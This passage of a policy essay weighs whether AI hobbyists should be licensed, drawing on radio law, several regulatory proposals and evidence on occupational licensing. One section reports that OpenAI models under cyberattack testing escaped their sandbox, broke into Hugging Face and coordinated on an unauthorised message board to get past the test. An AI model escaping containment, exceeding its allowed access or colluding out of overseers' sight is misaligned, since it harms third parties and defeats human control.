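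A federal agency would also need clear authority from Congress, as the FAA learned in *Taylor v. Huerta*. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required explicit authorisation for rules of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

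### Why radio licences survived

Radio operators also need a licence to speak, and the Supreme Court has accepted this since 1943, when broadcasting networks challenged the FCC's rules on their contracts with stations. The Court reasoned that radio, unlike other means of expression, isn't available to everyone, because two strong signals on the same frequency can make each other useless and someone has to decide who transmits where. The FCC could therefore refuse a licence without violating free speech, though not because of an applicant's political views. In 1969 the Court used the same reasoning to uphold a rule requiring broadcasters to give airtime to people they had attacked.

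The scarcity argument doesn't carry over well to AI models. A thousand people can fine-tune the same model at once without interfering with each other, and copying a file leaves the original intact. In 1997 the Court refused to apply the argument to the internet for much the same reason. Graphics cards can be scarce in the sense of being expensive, but printing presses are expensive too, and in 1974 the Court held that the cost of starting a newspaper didn't justify making existing papers print replies from politicians they had criticised.

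Scarcity also justifies only part of an amateur radio licence. It is a good reason to limit power and frequencies but a weaker reason to require an exam. The FCC eventually stopped licensing CB users even though their channels were crowded.

Supporters of an AI licence could borrow a different argument from radio. Interference does the same damage whatever the operator is saying, and they could argue that the government would likewise license weights for what they do, not for any message. But a radio operator causes interference as soon as he transmits, while a published model usually does harm only when someone else misuses it. The Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. That is a reasonable answer to phishing emails, but much less convincing for a biological weapon, because punishment would come after many people had died.

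## Who argues for and against licensing small developers?

The best-known proposals for licensing AI developers target a few large companies. Hobbyists come up in the debate mainly because a rule written for those companies might accidentally cover hobbyists too, or take away the base models they rely on. The case for licensing hobbyists themselves rests mostly on experience with licensing older hobbies.

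### What the proposals would require of an individual

In 2023, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a licensing system for "frontier" AI that nearly covered hobbyists by mistake. One of its tests was the amount of training data. Critics pointed out that Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 would meet this test, and that each of the more than 3,000 models then on Hugging Face with Llama 2's name might need government review. They expected future image generators to meet the test too, which would bring in the hobbyists who publish adapters for them.

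The Center dropped the data test. It promised to exempt existing open models and to offer a fast exemption for clearly safe ones. It also planned tiers, where developers in the lower ones would have to report and only those in the higher ones would need a licence. Most individuals would then have had no obligations, or at most a form to file. But the Center accepted that its rules would still affect people who built on the largest companies' models, and one critic expected those companies to treat fines as a business expense while independent developers stopped work and waited for permission.

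Avin's *AI Regulation* proposes a flow chart that excludes small developers from the start. It covers only the "very small number of teams" able to build the most advanced models, which Avin estimates at less than 1 percent of developers. Before training, a team would estimate the risk from the model's expected abilities. A low-risk model would be subject only to ordinary law. A high-risk model would need a licence from a national regulator or approval from a recognised peer review, and training a very high-risk model would be a serious crime.

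Avin's scheme would still affect hobbyists, who would get strong base models later but with more testing. A company would have exclusive use of its model for some years, much as a drug maker has a patent. Auditors would then check the model again, and it would either become open source or go to a public body that would run it safely.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It covers a model only if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer is a company that earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Hobbyists meet neither condition. In an essay of the same name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the scheme to the FAA's testing of aircraft. The comparison suits an exemption for amateurs quite well, because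 the FAA leaves hobby rocket fliers largely to their clubs.

In July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomed proposals that exempt weaker models built by startups and universities.

Either of Anthropic's positions would exempt a hobbyist who trains a small model, but they may differ on one who fine-tunes a very capable base model. The June framework exempts this person for lack of revenue, while a rule covering every sufficiently capable model could, read literally, require a test that no individual can afford.

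*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds requirements that make sense only for large laboratories, such as a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the same access as employees.

The bills under discussion in Congress also concentrate on companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. Hashim (2026) compares a leaked Anthropic draft with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The FRONTIER Act's licensing requirement applies to the outside evaluators who assess companies' models. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the government to persuade a federal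 court before blocking a model.

| Proposal | Where it leaves a hobbyist | Is the exemption deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, first version | Possibly licensed for adapting a popular open model | No; the group changed its tests after criticism |
| Center for AI Policy, planned tiers | No duty, or a report | Yes, for lower-risk models |
| Avin | Outside the scheme | Yes; it covers only the most advanced teams |
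| Anthropic, June 2026 | Outside the scheme | Yes, for all smaller developers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Exempt with a weak model; unclear with a fine-tune of a very capable one | Yes, for less capable models |

These exemptions are mostly meant for small companies. Amodei has said that Anthropic supported the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 to protect startups. Hobbyists also benefit because they are even smaller.

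### The dispute over thresholds

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, doubts that such exemptions would last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover much smaller startups. This worry is reasonable for startups but remote for individuals, because 10²⁵ FLOP costs at least $3.6 million at Vergnes's prices. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, that cost would take about 17 years to fall to $36,000.

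Individuals would have more to fear from a rule that added the base model's compute or cost to their own. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 70B on about a million worked answers. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A regulator could use either figure, depending on what it counted.

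Appenzeller and Perault write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI startups, and they prefer thresholds based on revenue. Revenue is easier to measure and shows which developers can afford lawyers. But it is a poor indicator of danger, and a revenue threshold would have exempted EleutherAI when it released GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT.

### The case for a light individual tier

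Someone can support a light licensing tier for individuals without thinking hobbyists are especially dangerous. An evening course could teach hobbyists to avoid common accidents, such as weakening a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and an exam would at least ensure that they had heard of the precautions.

When something goes wrong, it helps to have a named person to contact. If a researcher finds that a popular adapter gives dangerous advice, the quickest remedy is to contact its maker. FCC agents in Pittsburgh similarly stopped interference from a misconfigured radio by visiting its owner. In a volunteer training run with hundreds of computers, knowing the name of one responsible organiser would save a lot of searching.

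Hobbyists could also do much of the policing themselves. Amateur radio's volunteer monitors settle most problems with a friendly notice, and rocket club members inspect each other's work before a launch. Experienced AI developers could review published models, and would probably understand the mistakes better than a government inspector.

People would be more willing to join if the certificate brought them some benefit. AI hobbyists might study to gain access to models that companies restrict, as radio amateurs do to gain extra frequencies. An amateur security researcher with no employer currently has trouble proving that their purpose is good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar problem among professionals, whose authorised tests of clients' defences often trigger a model's refusals. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) recommends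 "tiered access with real accountability attached", and a respected hobby certificate could be one way to earn it.

This is a good argument for training and a certificate, but a weaker one for making either compulsory. Volunteer monitors can hear every radio signal in range, while reviewers of AI models would see only what people chose to publish. The studies of teenage drivers also suggest that restrictions on beginners prevent more crashes than lessons do, and a light tier would have few restrictions.

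### Howard on the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches programmers to train their own models, made one of the fullest arguments against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possible licences for the most advanced models.

He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, just as no manufacturer can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore allow the public only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while the companies' own staff keep access to the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and anyone who wants power will try to steal the model or take control of the company. The licensing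 board, which decides who may build such models, could become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard would regulate uses instead. People who do harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive equipment, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose the connection and sometimes pass a safety check first. He also thinks that if more people had full access, more people would find and fix threats.

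His argument is strongest against a licence that only a few companies can get. An exam that anyone can take and pass concentrates very little power. Amateur radio has this kind of exam, and more than 700,000 Americans hold a licence. But his argument would apply to a higher tier that controlled access to the best open-weight models, particularly if examiners could refuse people at their discretion.

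Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument is weaker now that developers let models act on computers during training and testing, since a model can do damage before its release.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. According to Mishcon de Reya, the models found a flaw in the software that supplied packages to their closed test environment, and used it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

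On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the AI attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The evaluator METR found that the attack was much larger than people had thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to find a way past the test.

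Opponents of licensing hobbyists can fairly point out that no hobbyist was involved. The models were closed and belonged to a laboratory with far more expertise than any exam for individuals would require. Few hobbyists could afford to run 1,200 advanced agents at once.

The incident doesn't show that hobbyists are safe, however. Open-weight models reach similar abilities some months later, and a hobbyist's test environment is likely to be less secure than OpenAI's. The incident does suggest that technical precautions, such as properly isolating an agent from the internet, matter more than the operator's qualifications. An authority worried about this kind of accident should start with the laboratories.

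### Industry's defence of open weights

The intrusion became part of a wider argument that summer about open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two laboratories' position put them at odds with many researchers and startups, and noted that companies with closed models stand to benefit when open ones face more scrutiny. Two days later, more than 200 companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI signed it, along with Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but Anthropic did not.

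Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that a closed company might miss. They admit that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

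Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders more. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. Hugging Face's staff had needed an open-weight model to investigate the July attack, which supports the signatories' view for cybersecurity. Both sides could be right about different dangers, which favours testing models for particular abilities over a general rule on openness.

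The signatories wrote mainly about businesses and universities, but hobbyists depend on open weights even more, because few of them can train a strong model. A licence that made companies reluctant to publish weights would hurt hobbyists more than an exam fee would.

In August, Sacks made the more practical objection that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. He said it would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that most people support driving licences, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Kahn's reply works for an exam that a person takes once, but Sacks's objection is stronger if every model needs approval, since a hobbyist might publish several in a week.

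### Wheeler on conduct

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, opposes licensing AI partly because of his experience with radio. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that a licence excludes everyone who lacks one and sets expectations for those who have it. He thinks the expectations matter far more to the public and should apply to everyone who offers AI, licensed or not.

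The FCC supervised more than three million licences, and Wheeler found them a blunt tool. Broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their frequencies, but over time the industry got many of these duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

He also expects "pirate AI". During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down an unlicensed station made up of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Free models make unlicensed AI at least as easy as unlicensed radio, and Kapoor and Narayanan also have doubts about enforcement.

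Wheeler's complaint about exclusion applies less to amateurs. A television licence is valuable because few people can have one, while the FCC will license any number of radio amateurs who pass the exam. Insiders can still push for exams harder than safety requires, as the ARRL did with incentive licensing.

Wheeler would keep two parts of licensing, published standards and an agency to enforce them. He wants the standards to cover a product's effects, and gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking doll that gave off a weak radio signal. Its manufacturer therefore had to meet FCC limits, but its users did not need a licence.

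### What licensing does to paid work

About a fifth of American workers hold a government licence for their job, so economists can measure the effects of licensing. Many do this by comparing the same occupation in states that license it and states that don't. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas used this approach in 2023 and estimated that licensing an occupation reduces employment in it by about 29 percent and raises wages by about 15 percent. In 2019, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of workers by 17 to 27 percent.

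The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that stricter licensing came with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Customers are poor judges of some kinds of quality, however, since dangerous wiring may work for years. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied a more important outcome, deaths among mothers, and found that laws requiring American midwives to have a licence reduced these deaths by roughly 7 percent between 1900 and 1940.

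These results don't apply directly to hobbyists. Most hobbyists charge nothing, so a licence can't raise their prices, although it might reduce the supply of free models. The same amount of required training could deter more hobbyists than workers. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that higher wages repay licensed workers for about 60 percent of what their training costs them, while hobbyists earn no wage. But many occupational licences take months or years to earn, while preparing for an entry-level hobby exam might take a few evenings.

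Applications for amateur radio licenses surged after the FCC dropped its last Morse test in 2007. This is a small piece of direct evidence that even a modest requirement discourages people who aren't paid to meet it.

The result on midwives supports licensing most strongly, because many of the deaths came from ignorance of basic hygiene, which training could correct. Accidents with AI models may have similar causes. But nobody has counted the accidents hobbyist developers cause, so it isn't known how many a 7 percent reduction would prevent.

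### Four substitutes for a licence

| Measure | Main cost | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with an exam | Hours of study per person, and an authority to run and enforce it | People who apply, and most publishers if hosts check | People who train privately or ignore the rule |
| Registration | Minutes per person, a database and some loss of anonymity | People willing to give their names | People who give false names or don't register |
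| Voluntary club certification | Volunteers' time, and study for those who join | People who want what the club offers | People with no reason to join |
| Liability | Little until someone is hurt, then lawyers and damages | People whom a victim can identify and who can pay | Anonymous people and those with little money |
| Duties on base-model makers and hosts | Tests and staff at a limited number of companies | Most people who start from a new model | People with older copies, foreign models or altered safeguards |

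Registering takes much less time than preparing for an exam. If 100,000 people published models, a ten-minute form would take them about 17,000 hours in total, while ten hours of study each would take a million. Registration gives the authority a contact but doesn't teach developers anything, and CB radio showed that a form achieves little when nobody checks it.

A voluntary certificate places no burden on developers outside the club and avoids most of the constitutional problems, because the government doesn't forbid anyone to publish. How many developers it reaches depends on what the club can offer, so an AI club would need something as useful as the rocket clubs' insurance and launch sites, perhaps access to restricted models or free time on rented processors.

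Liability makes developers pay for carelessness without deciding in advance who is competent. Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent settles whether a company is negligent if it releases an open-weight model that someone later uses in a large attack. Amodei wants safety regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability is even weaker against individuals, since someone with $50,000 who causes $50 million of damage can pay only 0.1 percent of it. Club insurance would help with ordinary accidents, but insurers rarely cover deliberate crimes.

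Duties on base-model makers reach the most people for the least effort. If 50 leading base models appeared each year, running a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' on each would cost about $22 million a year in participant payments. Doing the same for every new model on Hugging Face would cost more than $1 billion a day. Hobbyists would have no new paperwork, and the tests would examine the base model, which supplies most of the ability of models built on it.

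The main risk for hobbyists is that model makers who face heavy obligations may stop publishing weights. Pre-release tests also can't stop someone from later removing a model's safeguards, so testers would have to judge what the model could do without them. A model that is dangerous without its safeguards is dangerous no matter who uses it, and licensing the people who download it would add little protection once its weights were public.
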